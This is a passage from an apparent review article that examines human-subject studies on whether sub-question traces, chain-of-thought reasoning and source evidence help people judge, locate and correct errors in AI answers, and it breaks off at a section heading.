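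Hu and colleagues suspect that the version with expert layouts learned to imitate them and became less predictable as a result. It could display a sensible sequence of modules while solving the problem in some other way. The self-taught version was not trained to match any particular sequence, so its layout may have been closer to the steps its answer required. This explanation is plausible, since other module networks have given correct answers while their modules did the wrong jobs. But the difference in predictability between the two versions could be due to chance.

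A simpler possible explanation is that a more accurate system's failures are subtler and so harder to spot, however well its display reflects what it does. Each system supplied its own 100 failures. The self-taught version got 7% of questions wrong, compared with 3.5% for the expert-layout version and 1.1% for MAC.

The study also had no group that saw the questions and images without the steps. Workers may have predicted some failures just from how complicated a question was, so the 62.5% can't all count as a benefit of the steps.

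### Sub-questions and sub-answers

Xie and colleagues included such a control in their study of HotpotQA questions. They used T5-Base, a small end-to-end model, and gave it each question together with the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then asked the same model two sub-questions separately, with the same paragraphs. One screen from the experiment showed these questions and answers:

| Question | T5's answer |
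|---|---|
| How close to Louisville was Randal Malone born? | 107 mi southwest |
| Sub-question: Where was Randal Malone born? | Owensboro, Kentucky |
| Sub-question: How close is Owensboro to Louisville? | 107 mi |

Participants judged whether the answer to the main question was correct. The sample contained 100 questions, 50 of which T5 had answered correctly. Each of the 50 participants judged all 100 questions, 20 in each of five conditions. The researchers rotated the sets of questions between groups so that every question appeared in every condition.

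| What participants saw with the question | Accuracy | Matthews correlation (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 58.17% | 19.15 |
| Answer and sub-questions | 56.57% | 15.41 |
| Answer, sub-questions and sub-answers | 63.50% | 29.50 |
| Sub-questions and sub-answers | 53.07% | 8.29 |
| Passage, sub-questions and sub-answers | 57.00% | 14.79 |

Accuracy rose by 5.3 points when people saw the sub-questions and sub-answers as well as the answer, though the standard errors suggest a range of roughly 1 to 9 points. This condition was significantly better than each of the others. Sub-questions without their answers didn't help. People who saw only the question and answer still beat chance by 8 points, so a score above 50% is not enough evidence that steps help.

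The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely people's judgments match the facts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers that people accepted, and $TN$ is the number of wrong answers they rejected. $FP$ is the number of wrong answers they accepted, and $FN$ is the number of right answers they rejected. A value of 1 means that every judgment was correct, 0 means that the judgments had no relation to whether the answers were right, and -1 means that every judgment was wrong. The table gives these values multiplied by 100.

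The Matthews correlation coefficient is useful because people tend to accept most answers. On this sample, someone who accepted every answer would get an F1 score of about 67, slightly higher than the 65.7 scored by participants who saw only the question and answer. That person's Matthews coefficient would be 0 by convention, because they would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

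The correlation improved from 19 to 29.5 but is still weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so without the steps, people's judgments accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether T5 was right, compared with about 9% with the steps.

The published figures also allow an estimate of which judgments changed. With only the question and answer, people accepted about 42 of the 50 right answers and 34 of the 50 wrong ones. With sub-questions and sub-answers, they accepted about 41 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The steps helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted more than half of them.

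The benefit could differ in ordinary use, where wrong answers are less common. T5 was right on 91% of the 676 questions from which the researchers drew their sample. If people judged 1,000 such questions as they did in the experiment, the steps would help them catch about 10 more of the 87 wrong answers but lead them to reject about 12 more of the right ones. Their accuracy would be about 79% with or without the steps, compared with 91% for someone who accepted every answer. The small increase in rejected right answers may be due to chance, and people who rarely saw an error might become less suspicious. Catching 10 more errors could still be worthwhile for a fact-checker who loses more by publishing a false answer than by checking a true one.

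### What the participants may have noticed

Accuracy fell to 53.07% when participants saw the sub-questions and sub-answers but not the main answer. The last sub-answer often answers the whole question, as "107 mi" does in the example, but participants couldn't see whether T5 had given the same answer when asked the full question.

A mismatch between the two answers is a good reason for doubt, and comparing them may account for much of the benefit. If so, participants were checking T5's consistency more than following its reasoning. A program could make the same comparison and warn the user. Such a warning would be a good baseline to test against the full trace, but Xie and colleagues didn't include one. Predicting whether an unseen answer will be right may also be harder than judging a visible one.

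The sub-answers were also a useful but limited signal of whether the main answer was right. T5 answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right, and 64% when it was wrong. If mistakes in the two sub-answers were unrelated, a reader who knew which sub-answers were correct, and accepted the main answer only when both were, would score about 65%. That is hardly better than the participants did, because many wrong main answers came with two correct sub-answers and many right ones came with a wrong sub-answer.

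The sub-questions may have contained a further hint. They came from training data for ModularQA, which Khot and colleagues had prepared with a program that worked backward from the correct answers. The second sub-question will therefore often name the correct linking person or place. If T5 had given Lexington as Malone's birthplace, the next sub-question would still have named Owensboro, and the participant would have seen that something was wrong. People who use a live system don't get this hint, because its sub-questions are produced without access to the correct answer.

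### How far the result applies to pipelines

The study is the best direct evidence that sub-questions and sub-answers can help people decide which answers to trust. It doesn't show that a pipeline's own steps do so, because T5 answered the main question in one go, and the sub-questions came from outside and played no part in that answer. In ModularQA, the last sub-answer is the final answer, so the two can't disagree. A reader of its trace would therefore lose the comparison that may have helped the participants most. But an error in ModularQA's first step would feed into the answer, so a visible mistake there should be a better warning than it was with T5.

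No condition showed participants both the answer and the passage. The passage made no significant difference when the answer was hidden, but people can't check an answer against a source unless they can see the answer. Many current search systems show links to their sources next to the answer. Readers who can look up the facts might do much better than 63.5%, and the steps might then add little or nothing.

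Decompositions that a system could produce by itself were less useful. In a second experiment, 30 new participants judged 60 of the 100 questions. They saw the answer along with sub-questions from ModularQA, DecompRC or ONUS, the decomposer from Perez and colleagues' system. T5 answered all the sub-questions. For 30 questions, another 30 people ranked the sets of sub-questions and sub-answers by how well-formed, relevant and informative they were.

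| Source of sub-questions | Prediction accuracy | Right answers accepted | Ranked most informative | Ranked least informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared from correct answers | 63.50% | 82% | 41.7% | 9.2% |
| ModularQA | 58.33% | 69% | 36.5% | 11.0% |
| DecompRC | 57.67% | 65% | 6.1% | 52.6% |
| ONUS | 53.11% | 54% | 15.7% | 27.2% |

People scored significantly lower with sub-questions from any of the three automatic decomposers than with the prepared ones (63.50%), and not clearly higher than with just the question and answer (58.17%). These comparisons are inexact because both percentages come from the first experiment, which had different participants and used all 100 questions. The second experiment had no condition without sub-questions.

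The main drawback of the automatic decompositions was that people rejected more right answers. They caught about half of the wrong answers, slightly more than with the prepared sub-questions, but with ONUS they also rejected almost half of the right ones. A badly chosen sub-question can produce a strange sub-answer even when the main answer is right, and readers may then reject the main answer.

### A preference for the less useful steps

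Participants ranked ONUS above DecompRC on all three criteria, although people predicted significantly better with DecompRC. For the question about the Pavillon du Butard, the first ONUS sub-question is about the French name for "the war", without specifying which war. DecompRC's second sub-question specifies the Franco-Prussian War. It is clumsier, but T5 can answer it without guessing which war is meant. If this example is typical, readers preferred the more natural wording even when it made the sub-question a worse test of the system.

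The rankings are valid for what they measured. Xie and colleagues told participants to ignore whether the answers were correct, and defined "informative" as helping them understand the original question. Sub-questions can do this well without revealing anything about the system. Different people ranked the decompositions and made the predictions, so we can't tell from the study whether individuals preferred the steps that helped them less.

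### Prediction studies from 2026

T5-Base is very small by current standards, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test by showing people a modern system's sub-questions and sub-answers. Lim and colleagues included a decomposed format, but every final answer in their main set of problems was correct, so participants had no wrong answers to predict. The closest recent studies used free-form reasoning or structured mathematical solutions.

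Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high school graduates judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough that they could follow an explanation. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1 and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

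| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results for the one-sided argument fit the first part, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. But people who saw R1's reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart better. They judged answers correctly as often as people who saw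 both sides.

These results are uncertain because 25 people judging eight answers each gives only about 200 judgments per condition. The 6.6-point gain from R1's reasoning could easily have arisen by chance. The pattern also differs from that of Xie and colleagues, who found that the steps helped people reject wrong answers. R1's reasoning instead helped people accept right answers and left them as likely as before to accept wrong ones.

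Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found R1's reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong. A tidy summary or a short list of sub-questions could remove that warning without making the answer more reliable.

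Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the counterfactual version of the test. Participants saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered one whether it could outrun a sports car. The model's explanation concerned only the original question, so participants couldn't copy the answer from it. They predicted better with the explanations than without them.

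This is encouraging evidence that explanations in ordinary language can help people predict a modern model's behavior. However, the explanations were free-form reasoning or justifications written after the answer, not sub-questions. The dataset does break each question into steps, so researchers could compare the two kinds of explanation fairly easily.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format much closer to a pipeline's trace. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, divided its solution to a school mathematics problem into self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, the facts it relied on and its result, and readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it used. The 80 participants saw either structured solutions or ordinary chain of thought, and judged two right and two wrong answers.

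People rated the structured steps significantly higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the answers correctly with structured steps and 68% with ordinary chain of thought. The difference wasn't significant, and the true effect could range from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 5. The study had no group that saw answers without reasoning, and the problems were simple enough that many people could solve them themselves. The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because each step repeated the context needed to check it. Schröppel suggests that this length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure.

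## Tests of whether the steps help people find errors

Someone who suspects that an answer is wrong still has to find the step that caused the error. Researchers call this error localization, and they usually test it by planting a known mistake in a trace and asking people where it is. They also need to show people traces without mistakes, because a format could make readers suspicious of everything and lead to false alarms, which are reports of errors in traces that have none.

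### Planted errors in six formats

Lim and colleagues ran the most direct test of sub-questions. They recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats: a direct answer, ordinary step-by-step text (chain of thought), several chains of thought with a majority vote, a plan that was then carried out, ordered sub-questions answered in turn, and a solution based on a stored template.

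The problems came from HotpotQA, from a set of school arithmetic problems, and from a set of logic puzzles. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. For nine of the 27, they made versions of the traces with exactly one error each. The error was either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

Each participant checked one of these nine problems in all six formats. Only some of the traces contained an error. For each trace, participants could choose "no error", name the faulty step or say that they couldn't tell.

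| Result | Step-by-step text | Plan first | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem in a flawed trace | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 24 of 26 (92.3%) |
| Named the right step, among those who named any | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Named the right step, among all who saw a flawed trace | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 19 of 26 (73.1%) |
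| False alarm on a correct trace | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |

Lim and colleagues report that people located the error correctly 95.5% of the time with step-by-step text and 90.5% of the time with sub-questions. Those figures leave out people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. Including these people widens the gap between the two formats from 5 percentage points to 14.

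The paper concludes that simple step-by-step text supports checking better than the more structured formats. The evidence that it works better than sub-questions is weak. Each participant judged each of these three formats only once, and the difference in false alarms is two people versus five. The paper reports no significance tests, but if the two formats were equally likely to cause false alarms, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" on a correct trace as a false alarm, so some of the five may have been unsure rather than mistaken.

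The poor results at locating errors in plan-first solutions are harder to attribute to chance. Readers may have struggled because these solutions can mention the same quantity twice, in the plan and again in the working, so a reader could notice the problem but name the wrong place.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the experiment, because most traces from a good system are sound. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 traces contain an error. At the rates in the table, readers of sub-questions would catch about 92 of the errors but flag about 188 sound traces, so only a third of their warnings would be correct. Readers of step-by-step text would catch about as many errors and flag about 69 sound traces, so more than half of their warnings would be correct. These figures are rough because they are based on so few judgments.

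The formats also weren't compared on quite the same kinds of errors. Lim and colleagues planted errors in HotpotQA traces only for the sub-question and template formats, because those allowed clean changes to a fact. The flawed step-by-step traces were therefore all about arithmetic or logic, which a reader can check by redoing the work, while some of the flawed sub-question traces were about facts in a passage. The published rates combine all three datasets, so readers can't tell how much this affected the results.

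Participants also saw six versions of the same problem, so they could notice an error just because one version disagreed with the others. That may be why they noticed a problem in 25 of 26 flawed traces even in the direct-answer format, which requires no reasoning. Ordinary users, who see only one trace, would probably miss more errors.

The sub-question traces didn't come from a pipeline like ModularQA either, since GPT-5 saw the full problem whenever it answered a sub-question. The study therefore tested how the layout of the steps affects readers, not whether restricting what each component receives makes errors easier to find. In a real pipeline, an early mistake could also change the later steps, which might make the mistake easier to notice or lead the reader to blame the wrong step.

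### Preference, trust and important steps

After the tasks, participants chose the format that had served them best in several respects. They also rated each format on a separate problem with no planted errors.

| Measure | Step-by-step text | Plan first | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful overall (votes out of 50) | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Easiest for detecting wrong steps (votes) | 16 | 6 | 9 |
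| Easiest for seeing where the reasoning went wrong (votes) | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Best for evaluating the solution critically (votes) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Would rely on it, from 1 to 5 | 4.04 | 3.88 | 3.52 |
| Easy to understand, from 1 to 5 | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.28 |

People's preferences partly matched how well they did with each format, though Lim and colleagues describe a sharp divergence between the two. More people chose step-by-step text than any other format for detecting wrong steps, and it had the fewest false alarms. The clearer mismatch was the sub-question format, which people voted best for critical evaluation although it had the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats.

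People said they would rely more on step-by-step text than on sub-questions. Every trace they rated was correct, so the ratings don't show whether that trust was justified.

The study also asked participants which step was most important for the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact. The researchers had no reference answers for these questions, so they measured participants' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the most important step, alpha was 0.30 with step-by-step text, 0.26 with plan-first solutions and 0.19 with sub-questions. For the supporting step, it was 0.07, 0.30 and 0.05, in the same order.

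Dividing a problem into sub-questions didn't help readers agree on what mattered, but low agreement doesn't mean that they misunderstood the trace. The U2 answer needs both the band's name and the year it formed, so two readers who fully understood the trace could still disagree about which step was more important.

Participants also had to say where the reasoning changed to a different approach. Between 56% and 60% named such a step in these three formats. The researchers count the rest as having missed a shift, but a straightforward solution may not contain one.

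### Explanations that are cheap to check

A reader can't tell from a clear list of sub-questions whether the sub-answers are true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI's answer that there is a path through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, which probably take exponential time to solve, although a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

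Checking a path drawn through a maze has limits. If the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a valid one. To tell which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest path to each. Question-answering traces have the same limits. A wrong step doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, and a reader needs both players' totals to check whether Michael Jordan played for more teams than Kobe Bryant.

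Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of the tests, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either could alone. In 21 of the other tests, working together brought no such gain. It did in the remaining three, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

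The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and it is easier to call an explanation verifiable after learning that it worked. Requiring a person with AI help to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone is also a demanding standard. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, an explanation could help them catch some of its errors and still leave them less accurate than the AI.

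They also object to calling reliance appropriate whenever someone accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge whether people rely on the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. This is a fairer standard for an individual decision, but counting errors is still the right way to test a trace, because a trace is meant to reveal something about a particular answer that the system's average accuracy can't.

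### Evidence from a source

Fok and Weld's list of five successes includes an experiment on factual questions that people had typed into Google. For *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) hired 525 crowdworkers, 75 for each of seven conditions. Each worker accepted or rejected answers to 40 questions, half of which the system had answered correctly. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer had no effect on the bonus.

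Some workers heard the answers from a simulated voice assistant and others read them on a screen. The explanation was a sentence from Wikipedia, a whole paragraph, or a one-sentence summary that the researchers wrote. It always came with the system's confidence in its answer.

| Information with the answer | Correct judgments, spoken | Correct judgments, on screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | Not tested |
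| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The evidence helped people beyond what they could learn from the confidence score, a benefit that many studies of explanations don't show. People accepted 40% of the wrong answers when they had only the confidence score, and 30% when they had a paragraph of evidence on the screen. The same paragraph was much less useful when people had to listen to it for more than half a minute, so the effort of checking an answer depends on how the evidence is presented as well as on its content.

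The study had no on-screen condition without evidence, so part of the apparent benefit of the written passages may come from reading instead of listening. The spoken sentence is the cleaner comparison, and it raised accuracy by 7.5 points. The study also left out questions that the system answered correctly but with irrelevant evidence. Real users would see such cases and might reject the right answer.

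Many of the remaining mistakes came from evidence that matched the question but did not support the answer. For example, the system gave 30 as the number of baseball teams in the National League. Its evidence was that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted 30 because the wording of the evidence was so close to the question, even though the evidence included the correct answer. A reader of a sub-question trace could make the same mistake at any step.

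These questions needed only one fact. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, looked at questions that need two, when the reader gets evidence for only one. In their example, the question is which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system wrongly answers Alicia Vikander, and the paragraph it shows about the film doesn't mention that she is Swedish. A pipeline could supply the missing fact by adding a sub-question about her nationality.

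Goyal and colleagues tested whether the steps help people find errors in answers to HotpotQA questions, and analysed the judgments of 95 people. Each person saw ten answers, seven right and three wrong. Some people saw only the paragraph that contained the system's answer, while others also saw a background paragraph with the missing fact. The background paragraph reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 61% to 47%, while acceptance of right answers stayed at about 88%.

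This is good evidence that readers need support for every link in a multi-hop answer, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which wasn't statistically significant. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. People with the background still accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even though they had all the facts needed to reject them. Highlighting the relevant sentences barely changed that share (46%).

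The background also seemed to make people more confident in their wrong judgments. Average confidence in these judgments rose from 3.55 to 3.89 out of 5, though the increase didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

Another group saw relevant background for some questions and irrelevant background for others. They accepted 93% of right answers when the background was relevant, but only 74% when it was irrelevant. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that people rejected more right answers when shown automatic decompositions than when shown carefully prepared ones. Adding an irrelevant step to a trace can therefore do harm. In the background study's main comparison, the researchers always took the background from HotpotQA's reference paragraphs, whereas a live pipeline has to find it.

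### Source passages and model-written explanations

A language model's explanation of an answer can save people from reading the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared such explanations with the source itself. They had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

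The paper gives overall accuracy and acceptance for each group, which is enough to estimate how many errors people caught. If $a$ is the share of judgments that were correct and $A$ the share of answers that people accepted, then the share of wrong answers they accepted is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a - A}{0.3}\right)$$

This works because right answers that people accepted count equally towards $a$ and $A$, so they cancel out and only the wrong answers remain.

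| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. People with the model's explanation accepted nearly every answer, including about 60% of the wrong ones. This over-reliance supports Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to give people something to check. The retrieved paragraphs gave them that and took less time to use than the full article, but led to more false alarms.

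The paragraphs were less suitable for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. Accuracy on these answers was highest with the full article, though the difference from the paragraphs wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Multi-hop answers also combine information from several places, so a few passages that match an answer's wording may leave out a fact the reader needs.

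The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of model-written explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether the answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer it received. The model sometimes rejected the answer anyway. Explanations from a model that had not been told to justify the answer might have misled fewer people. Still, many systems do prompt a model to explain an answer it has already given.

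A reader can check a sub-answer against the source if the trace includes the sentence it was taken from. If the trace only states, for example, that Randal Malone was born in Owensboro, the reader has another claim from the system to believe or doubt.

### Readers who can't check the answer

In the study of engineering entrance exam problems by Palod and colleagues, participants had no source to consult and were supposed to find the problems too hard to solve. The researchers measured false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

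$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

False trust was 47.3% when people saw only the answer, 41.9% with DeepSeek R1's reasoning and 40.9% with arguments for and against the answer. Reasoning traces slightly reduced false trust by the paper's own measure, although the paper warns that they create it.

Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they knew the answer, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with R1's reasoning. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. These subgroups are small, and each condition had different participants. If the pattern is real, it is some evidence against a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory, because the reasoning seemed to help people judge answers to problems they couldn't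 solve. They may have been able to check parts of the reasoning, or they may have picked up on cues such as how confused it sounded.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 undergraduates who were well able to judge the answers, having passed a placement test in mathematics and English. They gave the students competition problems with a model's answers. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each figure rests on about 150 judgments, so the small drop means little. But the justifications clearly did not help these students much, perhaps because they could work out most of the answers themselves.

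### Interactive displays

If the effort of checking matters, a better display might help even when the steps stay the same. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays of solutions to school arithmetic problems. One was ordinary chain of thought. The other three presented the same reasoning as text appearing one step at a time, as simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows from each value to the values calculated from it. They also had a summary of the problem, a colour for each variable and buttons for moving through the steps.

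The researchers randomly assigned each student to one display and analysed results from 125 students. Students judged ten solutions and named the faulty step when they thought there was one.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
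| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph is the most relevant of these displays to pipeline systems because it shows which results each step uses. Students with the graph found the faulty step more often than those with ordinary text, by 19 points. Guessing is unlikely to explain the difference, since the solutions had four to seven steps.

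The figures for judging whole solutions are much less informative. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every one wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether a display increased false alarms. Scores would also have risen if the graph only made students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions and might have tired the students.

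The statistics also contain a probable mistake. The paper prints identical overall test results for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The follow-up comparisons, which have separate results, show significant advantages for all three interactive displays on the first two measures but not on time.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of showing how the steps connect. Students judged the solutions about equally well with the three interactive displays, with no significant differences, and all three displays had the summary, the colours and the layout. A summary of the problem's numbers next to the solution makes it easy to spot a step that uses the wrong number. Testing ordinary chain of thought with the same summary added would show how much of the gain came from the graph.

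### Transparent models outside question answering

Seeing more of a system can also make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied this with models that predict apartment prices. They varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its internal workings or only its predictions. They measured how well people could simulate the model, how closely they followed its predictions and whether they noticed its mistakes.

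People were best at predicting a model's output when the model had few features and they could see its workings. But they didn't follow that model's predictions more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overloaded them.

A price model's workings are numbers and weights, which are harder to take in than two short questions about a band. But the experiment shows that a reader may follow exactly how a system got from its inputs to its answer and still overlook an input or a result that makes no sense. Designers of pipeline systems often treat following the steps and noticing errors as the same ability. For a long trace, it might help to show the answer and its sources first and let readers open the individual steps when something looks wrong.

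## Tests of whether people can correct answers through the steps

A reader who finds a faulty step in a pipeline's trace can change the sub-question or sub-answer and have the system rerun every later step. Readers can't do this with a justification that a model writes after answering.

### How an edit repairs or breaks an answer

Two hypothetical users ask a pipeline when the band that sang "With Or Without You" formed. The first gets a wrong answer and the second a right one, and each changes one step.

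| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Band the system found | Simple Minds | U2 |
| Original answer | 1977 | 1976 |
| Edit | Changes "Simple Minds" to "U2" | Changes the second sub-question to "What year did the band take the name U2?" |
| Answer after the rerun | 1976 | 1978 |

The first edit corrects the answer, although this user may not know when U2 formed. The second edit makes a right answer wrong. The new sub-question is sensible and 1978 is the correct answer to it, but the band formed two years before it took the name U2.

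Researchers can measure accuracy after correction, the effort it takes (in edits or minutes), and how many right answers people spoil. Suppose a system is right on a share $a$ of questions, and its users repair a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoil a share $s$ of the right ones. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a + r(1 - a) - s\,a$$

When a system is more accurate, its users have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they could spoil. If the system is right 80% of the time, correcting half of its wrong answers adds 10 points to its accuracy, but changing one in eight of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain.

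### Whether the answer follows the edit

ModularQA is designed to pass a changed sub-answer to the later steps, but a model using chain of thought may ignore the change. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 open-weight models track four letters through swaps between boxes and write down the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue.

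The smallest Qwen3 models carried the edit through to the answer 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. Many of the small models' failures occurred because they couldn't track the swaps at all. On problems where they had made no mistakes before the edited step, they followed the edit about 40% of the time.

This is encouraging for people who want to edit a large model's reasoning, but the models could reach the answer in this task only through the steps. When they did not write the steps, they did no better than chance on four or more swaps. Ordinary reasoning text is more repetitive. Nikankin and colleagues found that altering a single step in such text usually had no meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Somov and colleagues found that models follow edits that introduce errors more readily than edits that correct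 them, which is also discouraging for users.

### Simulated users who have the right corrections

The easiest way to test correction is to use a program that already has the right answer in place of a person. *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tests a system this way. The system answers questions from Freebase, a large database of facts. A parser translates the question into a formal query, and the system shows the parts of that query as sub-questions with their answers. The user can replace, delete or insert a sub-question. For example, someone who asked for the official language of the country containing Al Sharqia Governorate might see a sub-question about the country's capital, and change "capital" to "official language".

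To build the dataset, a program compared each predicted query with the correct one and decided what to change, and fourteen crowdworkers only rewrote its scripted sub-questions in natural English. With these corrections, the share of queries that were exactly right rose from 52.3% to 73.5%. Taking the parser's second choice, with no feedback, gave 55.8%, so most of the gain came from the corrections. More than a quarter of the queries were still wrong because the system sometimes mistranslated a corrected sub-question back into a formal query.

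In another experiment, a program found the errors and a trained model wrote the corrections. With a better parser, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.1%, and to 79.0% after up to three attempts. This simulated user intervened only when the query was wrong, so it could not spoil a correct one. Mo and colleagues planned a study with real users but did not include one in the paper.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, compared editing with the usual way of correcting a chatbot, telling it in the next message where it went wrong. The corrector was again a program, this time with reference solutions to 20,000 difficult mathematics and science problems.

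| Rounds of correction | Solved after messages about the error | Solved after edits to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 86.7% |

Editing did better in every round, but the system also processed the edited text. It highlighted the change, hid the numbers in other steps, removed most of what came after the edit, and had another model rewrite the result as a new prompt. Success at correcting errors fell by about 23% without the text processing and 18% without the rewriting. Much of the advantage may therefore come from removing the old reasoning, which a chatbot could also do after an ordinary message.

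The researchers compared their simulated corrector with university students on 200 of the hardest problems. Within four rounds, the students solved 172 and the program solved 150. The program's totals for the four rounds were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems by how many rounds it had needed. If so, the close match is weak evidence that the program behaves like a person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on users who can spot the error, and that a model may follow a wrong edit and then justify it.

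### Real users who know what they want

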